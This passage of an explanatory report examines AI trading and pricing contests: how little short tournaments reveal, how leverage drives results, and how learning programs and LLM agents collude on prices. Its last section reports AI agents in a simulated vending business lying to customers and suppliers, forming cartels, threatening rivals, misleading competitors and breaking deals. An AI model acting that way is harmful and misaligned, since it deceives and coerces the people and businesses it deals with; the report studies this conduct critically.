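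Season 2 hadn't started by late November 2026. Nof1 raised $15 million earlier in the year. SUI Group says Nof1 will develop its own models for the season, which would give the organizer a direct stake in the ranking. According to Sina, Nof1 also plans a longer contest with more control groups.

### How little 17 days can show

Suppose a trader's returns above the risk-free rate average μ a year, with a yearly volatility of σ. The trader's Sharpe ratio is then μ/σ. Over T years, the expected gain is μT and its standard deviation is σ√T. Dividing the gain by its standard deviation gives the t-statistic that the trader can expect, which measures how far the result stands out from luck:

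t = μT / (σ√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is very good for a long record. Seventeen days is 17/365 of a year, and the square root of that is 0.22, so a trader with this ratio can expect a t-statistic of about 0.2. Researchers usually want at least 2, which would take this trader four years. Recording the balance every three minutes instead of every day improves the estimate of volatility but doesn't reduce the time needed, because the average return depends only on the first balance, the last balance and the time between them.

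The same trader has little advantage in a 17-day tournament. Against five traders with no skill and the same volatility, it would win about 22% of the time, assuming all six results are independent. A trader with no skill in its place would win 17% of the time. In a four-year contest, the skilled trader would win about 76% of the time.

The results of Season 1 look much like luck. The six returns average −28%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so the winner, Qwen, finished 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If all six had been equally good and their returns had followed a bell curve, the winner would, on average, have finished 1.3 standard deviations above it.

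Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating traders that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. When Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money, about 10% of the random runs did as well as the leader. But the leader was the best of six models, and at least one of six independent random traders would do that well 47% of the time. Ross found that by the end of the season, none of the models had done better than random trading.

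Luck averages out much faster in measures of how models trade than in measures of their returns, so it doesn't take four years of data to see that Gemini traded more often than Qwen. Contests like Alpha Arena are therefore fairly good at showing how models trade, at least under one prompt, but very poor at showing which of their habits make money. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that seemingly trivial prompt changes had large effects on how the models traded.

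### Eleven arenas

The finance blog Flat Circle tracked 11 live trading contests. According to ThinkAdvisor, every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two.

The first half of that finding is weak evidence of skill, because a profitable winner is easy to get without any. If an arena has seven models and each has an independent 30% chance of making money, at least one will make money 92% of the time, and the median model will 13% of the time. Across 11 such arenas, about ten would have a profitable winner and one or two a profitable median, which is very close to the real tally. Real entrants trade in the same market and so tend to gain or lose together, which would change these numbers somewhat. Reports that cover only winners give a much better impression of AI traders than the typical entrant's results support.

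Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, ran a seven-week arena that also used US stocks and covered the same weeks as Season 1.5 and beyond. They gave each agent $10,000 of simulated money and told it to maximize risk-adjusted returns. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 index rose 4.3%. These results are much closer together than Alpha Arena's, probably because leverage was lower.

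Jiang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 and Claude tend to repeat the market's consensus, and that they sold during a brief shock and missed the recovery. This may be what happened, but it is weak evidence of a lasting difference in skill. DeepSeek beat the index by ten points over seven weeks. If its returns relative to the index had a yearly volatility of 25%, that lead would be only about one standard deviation. DeepSeek was also the best of several models, which makes a lead of that size more likely to occur by chance.

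Researchers have also taken the format beyond crypto and US stocks. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced a live benchmark covering several markets. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a contest at the University of Hong Kong in which agents from ten model families trade foreign currencies.

### Thousands of agents on two platforms

The largest body of evidence comes from a company rather than a contest between famous models. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two systems that their own company, DX Research Group, built and runs. They therefore have unusually detailed data, but also a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, including the advice to invest in the software around the model and to train on data like theirs. But they report plainly that their agents lose money,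 and they list three earlier findings that they had to retract.

The first system, DX Terminal Pro, was a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, called vaults. An agent traded each one, and all the agents ran on the same Qwen model. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are joke tokens with very volatile prices, and paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. The median vault ended with about half its money, and 16% of vaults made a profit. Total withdrawals came to 92% of deposits, so some large vaults must have done far better than the typical one.

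Having 3,505 entrants instead of six reduces the problem of luck less than it would if they traded independently. These entrants shared a model and a market, and they often did the same thing at the same time. On March 1, for example, 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues therefore treat a day of trading, not a single trade, as the unit of evidence, which gives the tournament 21 observations rather than thousands. In their data, treating each position as independent makes the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

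The second system, DXAP, started in June 2026. Users created more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena used in Season 1. About 100 of the agents were active at any time. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Nearly all the active agents ran on one model, Qwen3.7-plus, so differences between them come mostly from the users' settings and written strategies.

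Users set their agent's risk level on a five-level slider. Each step up raised the leverage the agent chose by 0.425, or about 1.7 from the lowest level to the highest. When a user named a leverage figure in the written strategy, the agent followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84). The text therefore clearly mattered a lot for leverage, although the paper stresses that settings matter more than text. In either case the user chose the risk, and market conditions had almost no influence on it.

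Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the market's volatility over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile group than in the calmest, yet median leverage was 5 in all six. Under the Kelly rule, which divides expected return by variance, a trader who expects the same return in both markets should hold a position about 1/32 as large in the more volatile one. Even a trader who expects return to rise in proportion to volatility should hold a position 1/5.7 as large. The agents' typical positions were instead somewhat larger in volatile markets. The median loss per trade rose from 0.1% in the calmest group to 1.0% in the most volatile.

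An exchange liquidates a leveraged position, closing it by force, when losses have used up nearly all of the money behind it. The fleet's 205 liquidations accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price momentum and were set to the maximum trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Their liquidation rate was about 18%, compared with a little over 1% for all other agents. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

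Users chose these settings, and those who picked maximum frequency may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that frequency causes liquidations. Telling agents to work out the risk didn't solve the problem. Agents that stated before a trade how far the price could move before liquidation made bets of the same size and were liquidated more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 1.2%.

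A simple rule that closed every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding very large losses, which is worth much less in a contest with one prize.

Barton and colleagues compared eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents sorted by starting date, and found none that was reliably profitable. An agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. People who copied the leaders would therefore have copied their settings, including risky ones, without getting better results.

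Better models might not have helped much either. The researchers replayed 416 situations from the live system and had three frontier models choose what to do. Each model's choices fell short of the best achievable result by an average of 2.63% to 2.64%, a range far too narrow to separate the models. When the models had to make a trade, their picks were about as good as random ones, so none showed any skill over these short horizons that could have set it apart. Claude Fable 5 was much more consistent than the two Qwen models, however, changing its choice in 35% of repeated cases compared with 90% to 95% for the Qwen models.

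The DXAP record also contains a cleaner test of how a visible ranking affects agents, though it ranks coins rather than agents. Each agent's screen lists only the three coins that have risen most. Coins just above and just below this cutoff are nearly alike, yet agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as one would expect without the cutoff. Since seeing a ranking can change what agents buy, Alpha Arena's ranking may well have affected its entrants too, but the DXAP result doesn't show whether it made them bolder or more careful.

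Most DXAP trades used simulated money. The simulation ignored slippage, the loss from a price moving while an order goes through, and it liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. With real money, the fleet's liquidations would probably have come earlier and cost more.

### Reading tomorrow's newspaper

In live markets it is hard to tell whether a model lost money because it guessed wrong or because it bet too much. The investment firm Elm Wealth has a game that separates the two. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) showed four models the front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* for 15 past days, with any mention of market moves removed. Before each day's trading, the models could bet on US stocks and long-term government bonds, with leverage. They started with $1 million of play money and were told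 to act like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor who had no other savings but whose pension covered basic needs.

Such an investor shouldn't take enormous risks. The researchers calculated that even a player as good as Claude should have kept the standard deviation of its daily returns between 7.5% and 15%. The standard versions of the models had standard deviations of 19% to 39%, and their stock bets averaged 7 to 12 times their wealth. Grok's average daily return was 4.5%, but it ended with slightly less than it started with because its returns varied so much. Its standard deviation was 35%, so the growth formula, which subtracts half the variance from the average return, gives about −1.6% a day. The researchers estimate that Grok would have ended with $1.27 million if it had made the same bets at 40% of the size.

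The models knew the theory. Asked to bet on a biased coin, all four correctly explained the Kelly rule, but they didn't apply it to stocks and bonds. Bell and colleagues then told the models to read *The Missing Billionaires*, a book about bet sizes that Haghani and White wrote, before playing. The table compares results with and without the book, using the high-reasoning versions of every model except Grok:

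| Model | Stock bet without book | Final wealth | Stock bet with book | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.2× | $3.34 million | 1.7× | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 6.1× | $2.76 million | 1.1× | $1.20 million |
| Grok | 11.9× | $0.97 million | 2.2× | $1.12 million |
| Gemini | 14.6× | $0.53 million | 3.3× | $1.30 million |

With the book, all four models made money, and their bets suited the investor described in their instructions much better. Yet a leaderboard of final wealth would put Claude and ChatGPT without the book in the top two places, far ahead of the same models with it, and Gemini and Grok without the book in the bottom two. The models without the book ended up at both extremes because they made large bets.

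The models may be less skilled than their results suggest. Each model played ten rounds, but all ten used the same 15 days. A round contains only 30 guesses about direction, and repeating it adds little evidence. The standard Claude was right about 61% of the time, or on roughly 18 of the 30 guesses, and random guessing would do at least that well 18% of the time. The high-reasoning version got about 20 right, which random guessing would match or beat 5% of the time. The models may also have recognized some of the days from their training data, although the researchers monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok for signs of this.

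Elm Wealth also let visitors to its website play against the AIs. Their average leverage, stocks and bonds combined, was 30 times their wealth, compared with 25 times for people who played alone. They used the maximum on 10% of plays, compared with 6% for solo players. Bell and colleagues suggest that competition made people forget sensible bet sizes.

That could well be true, but nobody assigned the players to the two versions at random. The solo data come from an earlier version of the game, and a contest against AI may attract people who like to gamble. The rivalry also had no obvious effect on the players' results. About half made money and a fifth went bust, much the same as when people played alone.

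## When the score rewards price collusion and when it punishes it

The entrants in Alpha Arena traded in markets far too large for them to move, so one model's profit hardly depended on what the others did. But when sellers compete for the same customers, a seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rivals, while all of them can earn more if they raise prices together. A score based on profit therefore gives them a reason to collude, and they may do so without exchanging messages. Whether collusion also improves an entrant's rank depends on whom the organizer compares it with.

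### How a pricing program learns to punish

The best-known demonstration comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two learning programs each run one firm. In every period both firms set a price at the same time, and customers buy from one of them or from neither. The products are similar but not identical, so a firm that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers but not all of them. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells:

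q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The competitive price is about 1.47, where neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The programs start out knowing none of this. They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so with 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the one entry it has just tried:

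new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on the future, and "best next Q" is the highest value in the table for the situation the firm now faces. Suppose an entry is 5, the firm earns 0.3, and the best next value is 5.2. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry rises to 5.036. At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and choose the price with the highest value in the table more often.

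Because the situation includes the rival's last price, the table can store different responses to a rival that kept its price high and a rival that cut it. If the rival answers price cuts with its own, undercutting brings one good period followed by several bad ones, so the table's value for undercutting falls.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index that is 0 at competition and 1 at monopoly:

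profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Economists usually define collusion as requiring that firms punish anyone who cuts prices, so high prices alone don't prove it. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In one common outcome, both firms had settled on a price of 1.78. By the demand formula, a cut from there to 1.61 raises the cheater's profit for that period from 0.323 to 0.355. The rival responded by dropping its own price to about 1.54, whatever the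 size of the cut. If both firms charge 1.54, each earns about 0.250, so a single period of punishment costs the cheater more than twice what it gained.

Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The return to high prices is as important as the punishment, because programs that experiment will sooner or later cut a price by accident, and if the punishment never ended, both programs would be stuck at low prices.

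### Objections to the Q-learning results

These programs learn slowly. At a moderate level of experimentation, a pair took about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be years of trading even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. But simulation training would help less with an unfamiliar partner. When the researchers re-matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. An entrant that has learned to collude with copies of itself may therefore begin a tournament against strangers by competing.

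The result holds across the whole grid of 10,000 combinations of settings, but it requires programs that give weight to future profits. When δ is 0.35, the profit gain is only 16%, as the theory of collusion predicts, because punishment does little to deter a program that gives future profits little weight. The learning rule also matters. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showing that prices can end up competitive or not depending on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explore mechanically rather than at random, and that programs exploring at random learn genuine collusion. The reply defends the original result for programs that explore at random, but it leaves open how many commercial pricing tools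 do so.

The most serious objection is that high prices may come from poor exploration. A program that stops experimenting too soon may keep its price high because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. Lee lists several studies in which this produces outcomes that look collusive. The difference between collusion and poor exploration matters in a tournament because an entrant that undercuts a program that explored poorly takes its customers without being punished.

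Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their programs are not like this. They calculated the best reply to each program's final strategy and compared it with the other program's actual strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply, and on average a program's payoff was only 0.2% below what a best reply would have earned. When they removed the programs' memory, which makes punishment impossible, prices fell nearly to the competitive level.

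There is also some field evidence. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that in German towns with two competing gas stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is consistent with collusion between the programs, although companies rarely disclose how their software works.

### Language models as pricing managers

LLM agents arrive already trained, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and left notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that the rival was also an AI. Their top priority was to maximize the user's long-run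 profit.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents with either prompt set prices above the competitive level. Those with the profit prompt earned close to the monopoly profit, while those with the undercutting prompt had a profit gain of about 55%, calculated from the reported averages. The sentence about undercutting gave the agents no new information, because agents with either prompt answered 20 times out of 20 that a lower price sells more when asked directly.

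To find out why the prompts had different effects, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. Prices rose by 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The swap also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The concern about price wars in the agents' notes therefore influences what they charge, although the measured effect is small.

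The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence that the Q-learners do. When a rival's price changed by 1, an agent with the profit prompt moved its next price by about 0.10 in the same direction, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by only 0.02. Fish and colleagues also told some agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should weaken the threat of future punishment and make them compete harder. The average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

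In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The profit gain averaged about 43%, with a median of about 60%, which was less than GPT-4 achieved but well above the competitive level. LLM agents that can write to each other have gone further and formed open cartels in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business.

Researchers disagree about whether telling agents not to collude is enough. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found the same difference between the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, and a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost and below the competitive level. Different models or wording could explain why the results differ. An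 agent that prices this low would earn almost nothing, so in a tournament scored by profit, its developer would have a strong incentive to delete the instruction. In Garra's experiments, changing the agents' incentives worked more reliably than warning them. A penalty based on expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and a randomized new entrant lowered them even more.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the setup around the model matters. Some identical agents playing each other ended up near competitive prices, while agents deployed differently coordinated on high ones. An auditor who inspects only the model and its prompt could miss this effect.

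Agents can also collude by dividing a market instead of raising a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which LLM-run firms with persistent memory sold several products and came to specialize without communicating directly. Lee gives more detail of an experiment by Lin and colleagues with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, in which two firms sold two products. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival, and each withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply. Some of this would happen without collusion, since firms make more of what they can make cheaply. Withdrawal beyond what competition would produce is the sign of collusion, because it leaves each firm with close to a monopoly.

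### What happens when the models differ

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, whereas a tournament pairs different agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that collusion weakens when agents differ in patience, data or model size. Lee's results are less uniform. He put the cheapest models from four providers into four-firm markets, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods. The competitive price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

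When all four firms used the same model, the average profit gain was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for DeepSeek's model and −15% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's figure is negative because in 14 of its 20 runs prices drifted to around 3, so far above the monopoly price that customers left the market, and not because it competed hard. Gemini made a similar mistake in four runs, where its agents stayed at 3.00, the price they opened at in every run. Each earned less than half the competitive profit while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in its notes.

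The profit gain averaged 31% across all mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to have higher profits than the average of the two models' single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and stopped cutting them early. Markets with Claude but without Gemini tended to have profits below that average. In markets with one firm per model, the gain was only 2%. No effect for an individual pair of models remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

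Lee calls the high-profit outcomes collusion, but most of them don't fit the stricter definition. After the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. Prices stayed high mainly because the agents had stopped reacting, so a rival could undercut them at little risk. DeepSeek's model did so in markets with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, where the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini firms 1.85. The six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini firms.

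### Traders collude by holding back

Traders with private information collude by trading less, rather than by charging more as sellers do. Each time a trader buys an asset they know is underpriced, they push the price up and reveal some of what they know to the market. If several informed traders buy aggressively, the price soon reaches the asset's true value and the profit disappears, so they can keep trading at a good price for longer if they all hold back.

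In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that reinforcement-learning traders learn this restraint without agreement or communication. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 trading model, with Q-learning programs as the informed traders. In Kyle's model, some people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and their orders partly hide those of the informed traders.

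The programs learn to collude in two ways, one of which is a price-trigger strategy. Each program trades cautiously as long as the price behaves as expected and trades aggressively after a suspicious move, which punishes whoever caused it. According to Dou and colleagues, this strategy emerges when there is little random trading and investors who don't respond to information are very common. The first condition makes sense because a program has to distinguish cheating from chance to punish it.

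Under other conditions the programs collude through what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If a program tries a large order and random trading moves the price against it, the program marks large orders as bad and rarely tries them again, so it doesn't discover that they are profitable on average. If all the programs do this, they all trade cautiously and profit without punishing each other.

Critics of the pricing studies would call this second route a failure to learn, but it still raises the traders' profits and makes prices less informative for everyone else. The two routes probably differ in how well they would survive in a tournament, since programs with a price-trigger strategy would retaliate against an aggressive newcomer and programs that had stopped experimenting would not.

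Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion," asking how traders can have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intent. The objection matters in law, where antitrust cases usually require an agreement. A scoreboard measures profit regardless of intent, so the dispute over the word doesn't affect a ranking.

### Two firms, two ways of ranking them

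Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit and each decides how much to produce. If their total output is Q, the price is 100 − Q. In ordinary competition each firm produces 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If they collude, each produces 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.5.

Now suppose one firm raises its output from 30 to 45 while the other stays at 30. The price falls to 25, which leaves a profit of 15 per unit. The first firm earns 15 × 45 = 675, which is 225 less than before, while its rival earns 15 × 30 = 450. Raising output was a mistake if the firm wants profit, but it turned a tie into a win by 225. Economists call this spite, meaning that a firm accepts a loss to inflict a bigger one on its rival.

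Spite is the best policy here against any rival. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, each unit earns 90 − q₁ − q₂, and the first firm's lead is:

(90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²)

The first bracket depends only on the firm's own output, and it is largest when q₁ is 45. A firm that cares only about its lead should therefore produce 45 whatever its rival does. If both firms produce 45, the price falls to 10 and neither makes a profit.

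An organizer could instead run several separate markets and rank all the firms together by profit:

| Pair of firms | Outputs | Profits | Rank within the pair | Rank among all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 22.5 and 22.5 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 | Tied | Tied 1st |
| Ordinary | 30 and 30 | 900 and 900 | Tied | Tied 3rd |
| One spiteful | 45 and 30 | 675 and 450 | 1st and 2nd | 5th and 6th |

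The spiteful firm wins its own market and comes fifth overall. The colluding firms gain no lead over each other, but they tie for first because they are now ranked against firms in other markets.

But ranking across markets doesn't protect collusion from cheating. Against a colluder producing 22.5, a firm's most profitable output is 33.75, which earns it 1,139 and would put it at the top of the table. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by producing more. If the rival responds by producing 30 from then on, and the cheater does the same, the cheater is still slightly ahead of a steady colluder after two rounds (2,039 against 2,025) but behind after three (2,939 against 3,037.5). Nothing can punish a firm that cheats in the last round, so a contest with a known end is less favorable to collusion than one that might always continue.

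### Imitation, memory and many markets

Economists studied this problem long before AI tournaments because they wanted to know which firms survive competition. Milton Friedman argued that markets eliminate firms that fail to maximize profit. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that this isn't generally true when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's output can move the price. A spiteful firm lowers its own chance of survival but lowers its competitors' chances more. If every firm is too small to affect the price, spite doesn't harm competitors, so this advantage disappears.

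Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, worked out where this kind of selection leads if firms imitate success. In the model, a fixed group of identical firms sells the same product, and each firm chooses its output from a finite list. Demand falls as the price rises. After each round, firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most, and occasionally one tries a different output at random. Every unit earns the same margin, so when the price is above cost, the largest producer earns the most and the others copy it. When the price is below cost, the largest producer loses the most and the others copy the smallest. In the long run, the price equals marginal cost. In the example above, the two firms would each produce 45 and earn nothing, without either intending to harm the other.

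Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) that the theory's prediction fails if firms' fixed costs differ even slightly. Any outcome in which the firms all act alike will then occur some of the time. But in their experiment with people, the price-equals-cost outcome still predicted behavior well.

Memory also changes the result. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) let firms copy the most profitable output from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. The firm that raises its output to 45 beats its rival by 675 to 450, but both firms can remember earning 900 the round before, so they have a reason to go back to 30. With even one round of memory, the long-run outcomes include every output between ordinary competition and price equal to cost, or 30 to 45 in the example. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier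 (2017), in *Cournot vs. Walras*, note that this was proved only under specific assumptions about demand and costs. LLM agents that read logs of earlier rounds have this kind of memory, so a ranking within one market may push them less far toward spite than Vega-Redondo's model suggests. Memory alone doesn't lead these imitators to collude, though, because collusion would require outputs below 30.

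Adding many separate markets favors collusion. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets in which firms must earn at least the economy-wide average profit to survive in the long run, so they compete mainly with firms in other markets. Once some pairs collude and earn 1,012.5, the average rises above 900, and pairs in ordinary competition fall short and have to try something else. Under fairly weak assumptions, nearly every starting point leads to collusion throughout the economy.

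Fish and colleagues' LLM experiments show a similar reversal. Two agents with the profit prompt earned more together than two with the undercutting prompt, but when one of each shared a market, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. A contest would therefore favor the profit prompt if each prompt had its own market, and the undercutting prompt if the two shared one. The undercutting agent raised its own profit, so this isn't spite. Every agent was told to maximize profit, so the experiment can't show whether language models would sacrifice profit for rank.

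The table below compares Lee's four models by their profit gains in markets with four copies of one model and in mixed markets, where two models run two firms each. The mixed-market averages are calculated from his figures.

| Model | Gain with copies of itself | Average gain in mixed markets | Mixed markets in which it beat the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 49% | 2 of 3 |
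| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 66% | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 51% | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −15% | −21% | 0 of 3 |

Claude comes first if each model plays only copies of itself, though its lead over Gemini is well within the noise. DeepSeek comes first if the organizer counts wins. Gemini loses two of its three pairings but comes first on total profit across the mixed markets, because it tends to raise prices for everyone in the markets it enters. The average profit gain in Gemini's markets with GPT-5-nano is unreliable, since it was 5% in the first ten runs and 65% in the next ten. Without GPT-5-nano, Gemini still comes first on average profit and DeepSeek still comes first on wins.

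## Cartels and broken deals in a simulated vending business

The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments could influence each other only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machines and can also email each other. They have used email to set up cartels, threaten price wars and agree to truces they then broke. Misconduct is common in the Arena, but the agents that misbehave most don't reliably win.

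### How the Arena works

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, runs the simulation in two versions. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and the published score is an average over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

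Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine and bank account. They can trade goods and send each other money, and the agent with the highest final balance wins. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so a small price difference can shift most of the sales to the cheaper machine.

The simulation is known for its instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the agent's bank balance, quoted in Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The Arena's instructions also direct each agent to outperform the others and "maximize your profits relative to theirs," according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. When the year ends, the top earners may continue and the rest face shutdown.

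Relative score is therefore an explicit goal, and a cartel that every seller honors doesn't improve anyone's rank. But the passage doesn't specify how many agents survive, so two agents that force out a third might both continue.

Agents can report a rival's unfair behavior to the simulation's management. According to TechFeed, management never intervened in the July 2026 round, so any discipline came from the agents themselves.

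The possibility of a penalty may still have some effect. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.8 wondering whether a rival could report it for collusion. The model decided that no rule forbade coordinating prices and went ahead. Another time, it turned down a price deal as "risky and probably against the rules."

### A four-way cartel and a threat to cut off supplies

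In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in the single-agent version with an average balance of $8,017.59, beating Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478.16. Part of the profit came from deception, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The agent told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and it misled suppliers about its purchase history.

According to *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the fan site Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals in the Arena into a price cartel. Futurism adds that the price of water went to $3, and that Opus 4.6 steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and sold goods to those desperate for stock.

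The bad advice about suppliers could raise Opus 4.6's rank more than the cartel could. If four agents all buy water at $1 a bottle, sell it at $3 and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of $2 a bottle and they are tied. If three of them follow a bad tip and pay $1.50, their profit falls to $1.50 a bottle, and the agent that gave the tip earns a third more than they do.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model competed in a round against Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier hadn't billed. Neither rival did anything similar, although Andon Labs had already found both more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

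The card gives no finishing order, so readers can't tell whether the threats helped. Anthropic regretted that Andon Labs had tested only an early version, and said the final model did somewhat better on related traits in other tests.

### Four rounds from April to July

The table compares conduct with finishing order in four later rounds. Andon Labs often describes a model's conduct in both versions of the simulation together, so some of the lies to suppliers may come from single-agent runs.

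| Round | Finishing order | Price collusion | Deception and broken deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 | Both models took part | Opus 4.7 made up price quotes and paid no refunds |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices and divided markets | None found for Opus 4.8 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did | Fable 5 lied to a supplier |
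| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, then Opus 5, then Kimi K3 | Sol proposed a price floor, Opus 5 a division of the market | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol 2, Kimi K3 1 |

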